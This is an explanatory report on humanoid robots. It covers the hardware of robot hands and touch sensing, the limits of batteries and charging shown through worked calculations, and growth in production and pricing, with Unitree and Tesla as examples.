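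A motor inside the finger avoids the long cable, but it has to be tiny. If it produces 0.01 newton-metres, it needs a gear ratio of 80 to press equally hard. Even if the rotor's inertia were only 0.0000001 kg m², that gearing would make the fingertip feel about 100 grams heavier to anything that pushed it. A house key weighs roughly a tenth of that, so the finger could knock it across a table with little sign of the contact in the motor's current. The low-ratio design that works well in a leg is hard to fit into a finger, so hands need separate touch sensors more than legs do.

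Every extra joint can also break. If each actuator had a 1% chance of failing in a month, a hand with 20 finger actuators would have about an 18% chance of at least one failure, compared with 1% for a gripper with a single actuator.

The Hindustan Times article says the best robot hands now match or surpass human dexterity, whereas Brooks says no human-like hand has shown much dexterity in any general sense. They may mean different things by dexterity, since a hand can have as many joints as a person's and move them faster but still be unable to button a shirt. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University quoted in the article, says robot hands can't match the sensitivity of human ones. People can easily find a single grain of sand by touch, or feel a small difference in temperature between two objects.

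### Can a robot learn touch from video?

Brooks's main evidence that touch matters is a pair of videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles the matches, drops one, can't pick it up from the table and takes about four times as long.

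The hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, with around 1,000 at each fingertip. Some respond to gentle pressure, which reveals an object's shape and texture. Others pick up the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, so a person can tighten their grip before dropping it. Muscles and tendons have their own sensors for stretch and force. A video records none of these signals. Goldberg, quoted in Scientific American, says video doesn't even show a person's detailed motions, because it is hard to work out three-dimensional movement from flat pictures.

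Brooks also complains that robots are learning the wrong thing. He suspects that people follow a plan and use touch to adjust how they carry it out, rather than simply reacting to what they sense. π0.7 partly matches this because it chooses subtasks separately, but it has no touch signal to adjust them with.

The match experiment is less decisive than it looks, because the woman did light the match. She had lost only the feeling in her fingertips and had used her hands all her life, which gave her a large advantage over a robot. But a robot that is four times slower could still be useful. Epoch AI says robots typically work at between a third and a tenth of human speed, and that long working hours can make up for this.

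One response to Brooks is to record touch. He describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed to it, about 10 centimetres from their own. The robot's fingers copy the person's, and sensors in them record what they touch. The wearer feels some of the force at the joints, but the device doesn't stimulate their skin. Unlike ordinary video, the recordings match what a robot hand would sense, but they leave out the forces in the wearer's arm. Brooks calls the work a step beyond visual data but still a long way from human touch.

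A more surprising response came from robots that worked without a sense of touch. In September 2025, Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks at Robust.AI, proposed 15 household challenges chosen to go beyond what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. According to IEEE Spectrum's *humanoid robot olympics*, spraying window cleaner should need a strong finger that moves independently, and spreading peanut butter should need the robot to shift its hold on the knife and grip it firmly.

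By December, Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15 tasks in Holson's test for humanoid robots, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Its robot used a key, turned a sock inside out and made a peanut butter sandwich. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) says most tasks took less than nine hours of new data each, though the robot succeeded only about half the time on average. Holson had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* (2026) quotes him admitting he was wrong to think that they needed force feedback or many-fingered hands.

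Holson explains that a camera on the wrist can show force indirectly. When the robot presses a knife into bread, the knife tilts, the bread squashes and the rubber on the gripper bends. If the rubber bends by half a millimetre per newton and each camera pixel covers a quarter of a millimetre, one newton would move the rubber by two pixels, which a network could learn to notice. Figure says its fingertip sensors can detect a weight of three grams, which would move the rubber by only about 0.06 of a pixel. A camera could therefore guide a butter knife but miss a match starting to slip, and it would be useless inside a bag, where its view would be blocked.

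These results are evidence against the claim that robots need touch sensors for such jobs. They are weaker evidence against Brooks's claim about video, because Physical Intelligence trained its robot on teleoperated demonstrations of each task. As the cup example showed, a gripper under position control squeezes harder the further its target position is inside the object. So recorded commands can preserve some information about how hard the operator pushed, even without a force sensor, while video of a person's hand doesn't. Video of people does help with some jobs, as Figure's home tests showed. Physical Intelligence also reported in December 2025 that skills start to transfer from human video to robots as models grow. But tidying toys and folding towels require far less sensitivity in the fingers than striking a match.

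Holson now thinks useful home robots are at least six years away, down from his earlier estimate of at least 15. He warns that a different table, light or sock might make the robot fail, and that each step towards generality seems to need about ten times as much data. He thinks touch sensors are far less advanced than cameras, more expensive and more delicate. When asked how a robot could find keys in a pocket, he said nobody knows yet.

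### Materials that could change the picture

Better materials could help with some of these problems, but the ones that robots need most are the least ready:

| Material | Main benefit | Measured comparison | Use in robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent magnets | More torque for a given current | Electric motors can be over 90% efficient | Standard in compact motors |
| Carbon-fibre composites | Lighter, stiffer limbs | 3 to 5 times as stiff for their weight as steel, aluminium or bone | In some frames |
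| Artificial muscles | Slim, soft joints | Natural muscle has 2 to 5 times the peak torque per kilogram of an ungeared motor | Not yet viable in commercial systems |
| Electronic skin | Touch over large areas | A human body has about 200,000 touch receptors | Limited by durability and integration |

The comparisons come from Burden and colleagues, and the verdicts on muscles and skin from Frey and colleagues.

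Stronger magnets would help every kind of electric joint. If a magnet's field were 10% stronger, the motor would need about 9% less current for the same torque. Heat in the windings rises with the square of the current, so it would fall by about 17%. That could allow slightly lower gearing, but it wouldn't change the robot much. Most compact motors already use strong neodymium magnets, whose supply is a bigger concern than their strength.

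Carbon fibre is also about ten times as strong for its weight as the metals and bone. But if the frame made up a third of an arm's weight, cutting the frame's weight by two-thirds would make the arm only 22% lighter, because the motors and gears would weigh the same. Plastics suit covers and lightly loaded parts. PEEK, a tough engineering plastic, has about half the density of aluminium but is nearly 20 times less stiff, so a load-bearing arm made from it would need thicker walls or reinforcing fibres.

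Artificial muscles are materials or devices that contract when they receive electricity, heat or pressure. They could fit where a motor can't, such as inside a finger, and could be soft enough to yield on contact. Natural muscle spreads its force over many fibres, so it keeps working if some fail. Burden and colleagues say artificial muscles may offer similar advantages, but each type has its own limitations.

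The sensors available for electronic skin are already sensitive enough. Burden and colleagues note that engineered strain gauges can detect far smaller deformations than biological sensors can. Animals' advantage is that they have a huge number of sensors all over the body, and the nerves to connect them. An ordinary gigabit network cable could carry the data from 17,000 sensors in a robot hand, which would total about 200 megabits a second if each sent 1,000 twelve-bit readings a second. Wiring the sensors is harder than carrying their data. Connecting 1,024 sensors in a grid of 32 rows and 32 columns takes 64 wires instead of 1,024, but those wires still have to bend with the finger, and the skin around them has to survive knives, grease and hot pans.

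### Twenty million bends

The risk behind Reflex's target of 20 million bends for its wires is metal fatigue. When a wire bends, its outer side stretches and its inner side is squeezed, and after enough bends small cracks grow until the strand breaks. The strain at the surface is

ε = d / (2R)

where d is the strand's thickness and R is the radius of the bend. A strand 0.1 millimetres thick, bent around a radius of 10 millimetres, stretches by 0.5%. Halving its thickness halves the strain, so flexible cables contain many fine strands. A finger has very little room for a gentle bend, which makes its wiring especially vulnerable.

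How long 20 million bends last depends on the joint and the job. A gripper that closed ten times a minute for 16 hours a day would take almost six years to reach the limit. At the same rate for one hour a day in a home, it would take about 90 years. But the leg wires of a robot that walked all day could reach it within a year. A robot that spends much of its time walking may therefore need new leg wiring long before its hands wear out.

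Some robot arms do last. Brooks reports that one of his former company's Sawyer robots ran for 35,236 hours, the equivalent of four years without a break, in an Oregon factory before it shut down in late 2025. Sawyer had no legs, and its success is little evidence of how long jointed fingers will last.

### What would decide the dispute

Finding an object inside a bag would test Brooks's argument more conclusively if it were part of a controlled experiment. Researchers could use a robot with touch sensors in its fingers and train two policies on the same recordings, giving the touch readings to only one. A third policy could learn mainly from video of people, with a small, fixed amount of robot data to adapt it to the hand. All three would try some jobs in plain view and others in which the hand hides the object or has to reach inside a bag. If the policies did equally well on every job,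 Brooks would be wrong about touch. If only the policy with touch readings could find a key in a bag, cameras would not be enough. And if the video-trained policy did worse even on visible jobs that need careful force, such as peeling an orange, the recordings would be a problem as well as the sensors.

Holson's remaining challenges would help show whether robots need fingers. Physical Intelligence's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and it could peel an orange only with a tool, which broke the rules. More data would not have fixed either problem, though the company expects a narrower gripper to fit the sleeve. Holson's follow-up, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, lists both tasks as still unclaimed, along with a version of the key challenge in which the robot may use only one hand. He has also added new tasks, such as turning to page 67 of a paperback while holding it and sorting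 a hand of five cards. A two-jaw gripper that managed these with unfamiliar books and cards would seriously weaken the case for human-like hands.

Durability needs a separate test, because a robot can pass all of these in an afternoon. An independent laboratory could run a hand through millions of varied grasps, exposing it to dust, water and occasional knocks, and record its grip force and touch sensitivity until a part failed. Makers would have to report every repair. If a hand could peel an orange but needed new fingertips every week, Brooks would be wrong about what robots can learn but right that jointed fingers aren't ready for industrial work.

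## How long can a robot work on stored energy?

Most humanoids carry batteries of less than 2 kilowatt-hours (kWh), according to TrendForce's *Humanoid Robots Near Commercialization as Solid-State Batteries Advance* (2026), and run for only two to four hours of an eight- to twelve-hour shift. On the body-first view, this gap is a basic limit, because batteries improve slowly and a robot has to carry its battery everywhere. It matters much less in a building with sockets, where the robot can recharge or change its battery.

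### Why a bigger battery helps less and less

A battery of mass m stores an energy of e·m, where e is its energy density. If a robot uses power in proportion to its total mass, it draws p·(M + m). Dividing the energy by the power gives the running time:

t = e·m / (p·(M + m))

- t is the running time in hours.
- e is the energy density of the whole battery pack, in watt-hours per kilogram (Wh/kg).
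- m is the mass of the pack, and M is the mass of the rest of the robot, both in kilograms.
- p is the average power per kilogram of robot, in watts per kilogram.

Suppose the robot weighs 60 kilograms without its battery, the pack stores 200 Wh/kg and the robot uses 10 watts per kilogram:

| Battery | Whole robot | Stored energy | Average power | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | 70 kg | 2,000 Wh | 700 W | 2.9 hours |
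| 20 kg | 80 kg | 4,000 Wh | 800 W | 5 hours |
| 40 kg | 100 kg | 8,000 Wh | 1,000 W | 8 hours |

Quadrupling the battery's mass gives less than three times the running time, because the robot uses a larger share of its energy to move the battery. The first kilogram adds about 20 minutes, but once the robot carries 40 kilograms of battery, another kilogram adds only 7. No battery, however large, could run this robot for more than 20 hours, which is e/p, the time a pack would last if it had to move only itself.

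A higher energy density doesn't have this drawback, because the pack stores more energy without getting heavier. Doubling e or halving p doubles the running time for every size of battery and raises the limit to 40 hours. The formula slightly overstates the running time of large batteries, since a heavier pack needs a stronger frame and joints, which increase M. Shi, quoted by the University of Wisconsin-Madison, adds that extra batteries reduce the payload a robot can carry.

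### Where the power goes

Some of the best measurements come from academic groups that recorded how much power their robots drew. *X2-N* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a humanoid that can walk on flat feet or turn them on edge and roll on them as wheels. Two groups measured the power use of Unitree's G1 humanoid. *Stay Seated* (2026) trained it to push itself around on an office chair, and *Identification of a Physics-Based Electrical Power Consumption Model* (Deniz, Vega and colleagues, 2026) studied its left arm. *Cellular-enabled Collaborative Robots Planning and Operations for Search-and-Rescue Scenarios* (2024) measured Unitree's four-legged Go1, and *Scientific Exploration of Challenging Planetary Analog Environments* (2023) measured a larger legged robot with an arm.

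| Robot | Activity | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| X2-N, 30.7 kg | Standing | 74 W |
| X2-N | Walking, commanded speed 1 m/s | 173 W |
| X2-N | Rolling with straight knees, same command | 111 W |
| Unitree G1 | Standing | 111 W in one study, 135 W in the other |
| Unitree Go1 | Moving at 1 m/s, with sensors and mobile link | 298 W |
| Exploration robot | Walking between two points, with short stops | 578 W |

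X2-N used 2.4 watts per kilogram standing and 5.6 walking. Larger, faster machines probably need more. TrendForce says the second version of Tesla's Optimus has a 2.3 kWh battery and runs for about two hours while moving. That is about 1,150 watts, or 19 watts per kilogram if the robot weighs 60 kilograms. The 10 watts per kilogram in the example lies between the X2-N and Optimus figures.

A standing robot does almost no mechanical work but still uses a lot of power. In the X2-N test, mechanical work accounted for less than 1% of the 74 watts. The rest went to the computer, the communications, the motor electronics and other fixed loads. Bent knees increase power use because the motors have to keep holding the joints. X2-N needed 12 watts more to roll with bent knees than with straight ones. The G1 used about 10 watts less sitting than standing, enough to extend its runtime on a 421 Wh battery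 from 3.8 hours to 4.2, but *Stay Seated* measured each posture only once, for a minute.

Walking uses even more energy than the table suggests. Over 16 metres, X2-N used about 8,100 joules on foot and 1,600 on wheels, a fivefold difference. (A joule is one watt for one second.) Dividing energy by power gives the travel time, which implies that the robot walked at about a third of its commanded speed and so took much longer. Walking also needs bursts of power. In the slowest walking test, power averaged 133 watts but peaked above 1,000.

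Most of the energy that goes into a moving joint turns into heat. Moving the G1's arm increased the robot's power use by as much as 27 watts. Deniz and colleagues estimate that 10% of this added power became mechanical work, while 42% was lost to electrical resistance in the motor windings and 38% to speed-dependent friction. The robot has to get rid of the heat. Ning and colleagues list overheated joints among the reasons X2-N sometimes failed to change from wheels to feet.

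Better control software can reduce p without new hardware. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) tilted gravity by up to five degrees early in simulated training, so that a G1 learned to walk as if downhill, and then removed the tilt. On the real robot, this reduced the energy used per metre and per kilogram by 16.3% when the training also included human motion data. Without that data, the saving was 4.5%, which was within the variation between trials.

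A saving on movement is a smaller percentage of the robot's total power use. A new controller cut the power the exploration robot used for walking from 475 to 403 watts, or 15%. But the robot also used 175 watts on standby, so its total power use fell by only 11%.

### The computer's share

NVIDIA (2026) lists the T5000, the larger module in its Jetson Thor line of robot computers, at 40 to 130 watts. If the 70-kilogram robot's 10 watts per kilogram covers everything except this computer, adding the computer at full power would reduce the running time from 2.9 hours to 2.4. The effect would be much larger on a G1, where an extra 130 watts would cut the standing time from 3.8 hours to 1.7.

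An occasional question to a language model uses little energy. *From Single-Shot QA to Continuous Perception* (2026) measured 943 joules for a 256-token answer from a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 running on a Jetson board. The 70-kilogram robot uses that much energy in 1.3 seconds.

Continuous control is more demanding. *VLA-ULAP* (2026) found that NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 policy used about 40 joules on a workstation graphics card each time it computed a chunk of movements. Computing a chunk every half second would average 81 watts on top of the card's idle power. *VLA-ULAP* proposes running the large model remotely and filling the gaps with a tiny network on the robot, which uses 0.12 joules per chunk. But remote computing also uses energy. Sending and receiving data over the mobile network took about 32 of the Go1's 298 watts.

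Choosing a robot's chip involves a similar trade-off. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) estimates that its policy would take at least 108 milliseconds on a 575-watt desktop card and 340 milliseconds on a 130-watt Thor. At those power ratings, the desktop card would use 62 joules per decision and the Thor 44. A slow computer can still waste energy if the motors have to hold the arm up while it computes. *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs* (2026) therefore measured the computer and a real arm together. Of the three fastest platforms, Thor used the least energy for the whole task, but a desktop card finished it sooner.

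Compressing the model doesn't necessarily save energy either. *LoopQ* (2026) used simulated tasks to test quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. On a Thor, quantisation never reduced the energy used over a complete run.

Chips improve much faster than batteries. NVIDIA claims Thor is 3.5 times as energy-efficient as its predecessor. Batteries improving at 7% a year would take about 18 years to make the same gain. Developers may well use the chips' added efficiency to run larger models instead of making robots run longer.

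### Fat and lithium

Shi and Pikul found that robots store less energy than animals, because batteries hold less energy per kilogram than fat. In an article republished by Stuff, Pikul puts animal fat at nearly 9 kWh/kg and lithium-ion batteries at about 0.25 kWh/kg, a 36-fold difference. A sled dog carries about 68 kWh, similar to a fully charged Tesla Model 3.

Electric motors are about three times as efficient as most muscle, but fat still delivers about 12 times as much mechanical energy per kilogram as batteries do.

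Despite this, a machine that uses very little power can travel far. Burden and colleagues report that a robot called Ranger walked 65 kilometres in 31 hours on one charge, using half as much energy per kilogram and per metre as a walking person. But it averaged about 2 kilometres an hour and only had to walk. A general-purpose robot also needs arms, hands and a large computer, which use energy even when they aren't doing anything useful.

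Pikul says lithium-ion batteries improve by about 7% a year, so doubling a robot's running time would take a decade. That rate looks too high for the energy ordinary cells store per kilogram. Sony's first commercial lithium-ion cell, from 1991, stored about 80 Wh/kg. At 7% a year, cells would have reached about 800 Wh/kg by 2025, more than three times Pikul's own figure of 250 Wh/kg. Growth from 80 to 250 Wh/kg over those 34 years averages 3.4% a year, a doubling about every 20 years.

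The best specialised cells have improved faster. In 2022 the American company Amprius began delivering cells of about 450 Wh/kg for high-altitude aircraft, an improvement of 5.7% a year since 1991. Robots need affordable, long-lasting cells, so Pikul's decade is probably optimistic for them.

A battery pack also stores less energy per kilogram than its cells do, because the casing, wiring and protective electronics add weight. *ToddlerBot* (2025) describes a small research humanoid with two battery options, a custom pack of cylindrical cells that stores about 224 Wh/kg and an off-the-shelf pack that stores about 138. The example's 200 Wh/kg is therefore reasonable for a good pack today. The 80-kilogram robot would need 320 Wh/kg to run for eight hours on a 20-kilogram pack. Reaching that level would take about 7 years at Pikul's rate of improvement and 14 at the slower rate.

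### Swapping and charging

Changing batteries can keep a robot working longer without better cells. TrendForce says workers can swap the packs in Agility's Digit and Apptronik's Apollo without restarting the robot, which allows nearly continuous operation. A 70-kilogram robot working around the clock would need a fresh 10-kilogram pack eight or nine times a day. If each change took three minutes, a fleet of 20 would need more than eight hours of labor a day, which is inconvenient but wouldn't make the fleet impractical. The Chinese company UBTech has shown its Walker S2 humanoid changing its own packs, which would remove most of that work.

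If the robot recharges its battery in place, the charger matters more than the battery. Let P be the power the robot uses while working and C the power at which it charges. Ignoring charging losses and the trip to the charger, the share of time it can work is

C / (C + P)

Battery size doesn't change the share of time a robot can work, because a larger battery gives longer runs but proportionally longer breaks. A 700-watt robot charging at 2 kilowatts, the rate Figure quotes for its Figure 03, could work 74% of the time. At 8 kilowatts, it could work 92% of the time. Boston Dynamics' Spot runs for 90 minutes and then needs nearly an hour to recharge, according to Pikul, so it can work about 60% of the time.

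LG Energy Solution, a South Korean company that supplies batteries to robot makers, says one of its cells can charge in about 15 minutes. Charging a 2 kWh pack that fast would take an 8-kilowatt charger. Pikul warns that fast charging heats a battery, shortens its life and often requires heavy equipment. A warehouse could share that equipment among many robots, but a farm with a single robot would find it harder to justify.

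Wheels further reduce the problem of short battery life. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Humanoid Robots and Lithium-ion Batteries*, an article from the market research firm Interact Analysis, report that wheeled humanoids typically carry more than 1,500 Wh and run for over six hours. One fast-charging break could be enough for such a robot to finish a shift.

### Better cells

Charging a lithium-ion cell moves lithium into the anode, which is usually graphite. Silicon can hold roughly ten times as much lithium per gram, but it swells so much as it fills that repeated charging cracks it. Makers therefore mix small amounts of silicon with graphite or build structures that leave room for expansion. Amprius's 450 Wh/kg cells use silicon anodes. If the rest of the pack added a quarter to the cells' weight, the pack would store 360 Wh/kg, and 20 kilograms would run the example robot for nine hours. Cells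 that can power a full shift therefore already exist, but a robot maker also needs them to be cheap and to survive years of daily use.

In a solid-state cell, a solid rather than a liquid carries lithium between the electrodes. LG says this prevents leaks and makes the cell more stable when hot, and it could allow a higher energy density. It might also reduce the risk of fire, which would matter more as robots carried more energy near people.

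Some humanoids already have solid-state batteries. TrendForce lists Xpeng's IRON, GAC's GoMate and EngineAI's T800, and says they run for more than four hours. That isn't much longer than the best humanoids with ordinary batteries. A larger pack or a more efficient robot could also increase running time, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the chemistry. Zhu and Wang think some suppliers use humanoids "more for storytelling than substance".

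Two research firms differ by about five years on when demand for these batteries will reach roughly 75 gigawatt-hours. TrendForce expects demand from humanoids to exceed 74 gigawatt-hours by 2035. SNE Research, cited by LG, expects solid-state batteries in robots to reach only 0.04 gigawatt-hours in 2030 and 76 in 2040.

Lithium-sulphur cells could in theory store several times as much energy per kilogram as today's lithium-ion cells, because sulphur is light and takes up a lot of lithium. But some of the sulphur compounds dissolve into the electrolyte, so the cell loses capacity. A short life is a particular problem for robots because they may recharge several times a day. At three charges a day, a pack that lasted 200 charges would wear out in just over two months. This makes Pikul's estimate that practical use is a decade or more away seem plausible for humanoids, even if aircraft get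 these cells sooner.

### Fuel instead of charging

Hydrogen contains about 33 kWh/kg, but the tank weighs far more than the gas. If hydrogen made up 5% of a full tank's weight and a fuel cell turned half of its energy into electricity, each kilogram of full tank would provide about 0.8 kWh. That is still about four times as much per kilogram as a good battery pack. However, the fuel cell and the small battery it would need for bursts of power like X2-N's add weight, and somebody has to deliver the hydrogen. Fuel cells suit long missions best because the robot can carry a bigger tank without needing a bigger fuel cell.

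Metal could be easier to handle. University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Aluminum-air battery cuts robot energy-storage mass by 41%* describes how a wheeled rover built by Pikul and Shi's team completed the same 60-kilometre mission as a lithium-ion rover with 41% less energy-storage mass. If both rovers used the same amount of energy, that means about 1.7 times the energy density, a gain that would take roughly eight years at 7% a year. The true gain may be slightly smaller, since a lighter rover needs less energy to move.

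The rover's battery reacts aluminium with oxygen from the air. The aluminium sits in a pouch, like a tea bag, which keeps waste from contaminating the rest of the cell. Small doses of water and potassium hydroxide replenish a gel that carries ions, and springs keep the parts in contact as the metal expands. When the aluminium runs out, a person replaces the pouch in under a minute.

A large part of the remaining weight is water. Pikul says a robot that could collect water from its surroundings could reach 1,000 Wh/kg. His team and a startup, Metal Light, are also working on automatic refuelling and longer-lasting air electrodes. A rover rolling steadily is a fairly undemanding test, and the team hasn't yet shown that the battery can power a walking humanoid, whose power demand has sharp peaks. A small lithium-ion battery could cover the peaks but would add back some of the weight saved.

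### Batteries in the frame

Designers could also store energy in parts the robot has to carry anyway, which would increase the stored energy in the running-time formula without increasing M + m. If 6 kilograms of the 70-kilogram robot's frame could store even 100 Wh/kg, the robot would have another 600 Wh and run for 3.7 hours instead of 2.9.

*Towards Enduring Autonomous Robots via Embodied Energy*, by Aubin, Gorissen and colleagues, describes several working robots that store energy in parts that also do other jobs. A small aircraft with thin batteries in its flapping wings operated 250% longer than designs with ordinary wings and batteries. A soft robotic fish could swim for more than 36 hours using a single liquid to store energy and move its fins hydraulically. Pikul says the fish had three times the energy density it would have had with a standard battery.

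These machines are small or soft, and the idea is harder to apply to a humanoid. If a humanoid falls and cracks a leg that is also a battery, it loses both the leg and the battery. Swapping a drained leg for a charged one would be difficult too. Aubin and colleagues raise a similar concern about robots that consume their own structure as fuel, because one local failure could disable the robot while much of its energy remained unused. Soft robots also have manufacturing problems. Kim, a Cornell researcher, told Tech Briefs that sealing the membrane inside a liquid battery usually takes rigid clamps, which stop the robot from bending. The Cornell group instead bonded the membrane to a soft housing.

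### Where energy sets the limit

The body-first argument is strong on energy storage but weaker on how robots will use it. Animals need large reserves partly because they can't count on regular meals, whereas a factory can put a charger at the end of every aisle. Zhu and Wang point out that most humanoid makers barely mention batteries when they launch a product, and that most of the discussion comes from battery companies. A longer running time won't make a robot worth buying if it can't do the job reliably.

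The makers' silence may not last. Robot designs are still changing so quickly that a custom battery ordered now might not fit next year's torso. By Zhu and Wang's estimate, humanoids also needed only about 20 megawatt-hours of batteries in 2025, too little to interest large suppliers much. Once robots can work reliably, their owners will notice every hour lost to charging. If fleet records showed that robots in a well-equipped warehouse regularly lost a quarter of their scheduled hours to charging or waiting for a battery, that would be evidence that energy is a serious constraint even indoors.

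Outdoors, battery life is already a constraint. If the 70-kilogram robot walks at 1 metre a second to inspect something 3 kilometres from its charger, the round trip takes 100 of its 171 minutes of running time. That leaves 71 minutes for the job, with nothing in reserve. If the site were just over 5 kilometres away, the robot would have no time to work. A vehicle carrying spare battery packs would help on a farm, but perhaps not in a forest fire or a collapsed building. Refuelling with aluminium would be most valuable in places like these. If robots learned to refuel themselves, that would also remove one natural limit on how long they can act unsupervised.

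Fast movement drains a battery wherever the robot is. In 2025 a robot finished a half-marathon in Beijing in just under two hours and 40 minutes, and its team had to change the battery three times, so each pack lasted about 40 minutes on average. A robot that folds towels beside a socket doesn't have this problem, nor does a warehouse robot that moves slowly and passes a charger throughout the day.

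## How fast can production grow and prices fall?

Worldwide shipments of humanoids have been doubling about every six months. Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, over twice as many as in the whole of 2025. Prices have dropped quickly too, but at Unitree, one of the two largest makers, most of the drop came from lower profit on each robot, and production costs have fallen much less.

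### How many robots companies have built

Research firms disagree about the totals for 2025. Omdia estimates about 13,000 humanoids (TechNode, *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says*, 2026), while Counterpoint estimates about 16,000 (Gizmochina, 2026). An industry alliance quoted by CNMRA counts about 20,000 from Chinese companies alone.

Shipment estimates differ more for the first half of 2026. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 humanoid robots, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts the number above 22,000. A Chinese industry report claims more than 40,000, according to Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026).

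Estimates for individual companies also differ. The alliance credits the Chinese maker Leju with more than 2,000 robots in 2025, but Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026) gives it between 150 and 500. Omdia puts Unitree's shipments at 4,200, while Unitree claims more than 5,500 in its prospectus, excluding two-armed wheeled robots. Comparing one research firm's counts over time is safer. Smart Analytics Global counted 5,100 humanoids in the first half of 2025, so its total nearly quadrupled in a year.

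The latest count is from Counterpoint in December 2026. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports that more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the third quarter. Another quarter at that level would bring the year's total to about 54,000. AgiBot, the largest maker, shipped about 4,600 in the third quarter, slightly below its quarterly average for the first half. Much of the growth came from UBTECH, which shipped about 1,000 robots in the first half and about 3,200 in the third quarter.

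Smart Analytics Global expects about half a million shipments in 2030, and IDC (2026) expects more than 510,000. Both forecasts imply growth of roughly 70% to 80% a year, much slower than today's. Musk's target of 20,000 Optimus robots a week by the end of 2027 equals more than a million a year, about twice what these firms expect the whole world to ship in 2030.

### Targets and factories

Tesla missed Musk's 2025 target of 10,000 Optimus robots by more than 90%. Eurasia Magazine estimates that Tesla shipped between 150 and 500 that year, while Counterpoint's estimate that Tesla had about 5% of the market implies about 800.

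Yeniçağ's *20 bin dolarlık gelecek* reported a plan to have thousands of Optimus robots working in Tesla's and its partners' factories by the end of 2026. In November, Tesla Mag noted that Tesla had not said how many its Fremont factory had built. Tesla was not among the top five makers in Counterpoint's third-quarter count, the smallest of which shipped about 800 robots, but the count may leave out robots that Tesla keeps for itself.

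Tesla took 46 days to remove the Model S and Model X car lines from its factory, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026), and has installed most of the equipment for a line designed to make up to a million robots a year. But it still has to resolve problems with about 10,000 components and production parts. A second plant in Texas is meant to make 10 million robots a year, according to Klender in *Tesla prepares to expand Giga Texas with new Optimus production plant*.

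A factory's capacity can be a poor guide to its output. Leju and its partner Dongfang Precision opened a line in Foshan, China, in late March 2026. Evidence Engineering's *Humanoid Robots in 2026* (2026) reports that the line assembles a humanoid every 30 minutes and has a target of 10,000 a year. Running continuously at that speed, it could build 650 robots in two weeks. Counterpoint says Leju shipped 650 in the first half of the year. Either the line was far below full speed or Leju had too few orders to use its capacity.

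### Why Unitree's prices fell

The average selling price of Unitree's humanoids fell 72%, from 593,400 yuan (about $82,600) in 2023 to 166,400 yuan in 2025. The Hindustan Times article mislabels this price as the average cost. According to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026), Unitree earned 868 million yuan from humanoids in 2025, which is 166,400 yuan for each of the 5,217 it sold.

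To find the cost, we need the gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs. 郑 (2026), in *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发*, gives it for each year. The 2023 and 2024 sales come from Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*, and the 2025 figure is what remains of the three-year total of 5,632 in China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). The 2024 price is an estimate, based on the 35.7% fall the following year reported by Cheng, in *What is the secret behind Unitree’s high gross margins?*

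| Unitree's humanoids | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number sold | 5 | 410 | 5,217 |
| Average price (yuan) | 593,000 | 261,000 | 166,000 |
| Gross margin | 88% | 69% | 63% |
| Production cost per robot (yuan) | 73,000 | 80,000 | 61,000 |
| Gross profit per robot (yuan) | 520,000 | 181,000 | 105,000 |

Between 2023 and 2025 the price fell by about 427,000 yuan. Lower production costs account for only about 12,000 yuan (3%) of that, and the rest came from lower profit per sale. Only five were sold in 2023, so the starting price mostly reflects what a few early customers would pay for something nobody else sold.

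Unitree also moved to smaller robots. Its full-size H1 sold for nearly 600,000 yuan in 2023. The medium-sized G1 followed in 2024 from 85,000 yuan and the R1 in 2025 from 29,900, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Wins IPO Approval as Robot Makers Face Tougher Profit Challenges*. The G1 is cheaper to make than the H1, so part of the modest fall in average cost comes from the shift to smaller robots.

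Unitree also makes real savings by producing its own motors, gears and hands, using the same designs in its humanoids and four-legged robots, and building largely to order. The evidence is clearer for the four-legged robots. Their average price fell by 16% in 2025 while their margin rose from 52% to 57%, so they must have become more than a fifth cheaper to make. Prices have fallen much further over a longer period. Righetti told the Hindustan Times that a humanoid his laboratory bought for around $1 million in the mid-2000s has a Chinese equivalent today for about $50,000.

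Unitree could halve its average price again and still cover its production costs, but halving it once more after that would require much lower costs.

### How to read a learning curve

Manufacturers usually get better at making a product as they make more of it. A learning curve describes this with the formula

C(n) = C₁ · n^(−b)

- n is the number of units built so far.
- C(n) is the cost of the nth unit, and C₁ is the cost of the first.
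- b sets how quickly the cost falls. Each doubling of n multiplies the cost by 2^(−b).

Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, assumes that cost falls 20% with each doubling of production, as happened with solar panels. He starts from a humanoid that costs $100,000 and increases production a thousandfold, which is about ten doublings. Ten 20% reductions bring the cost to about $11,000. But Todd notes that estimates for other industries range from 5% to 40%. At 5%, the same robot would cost $60,000, and at 40% it would cost $600.

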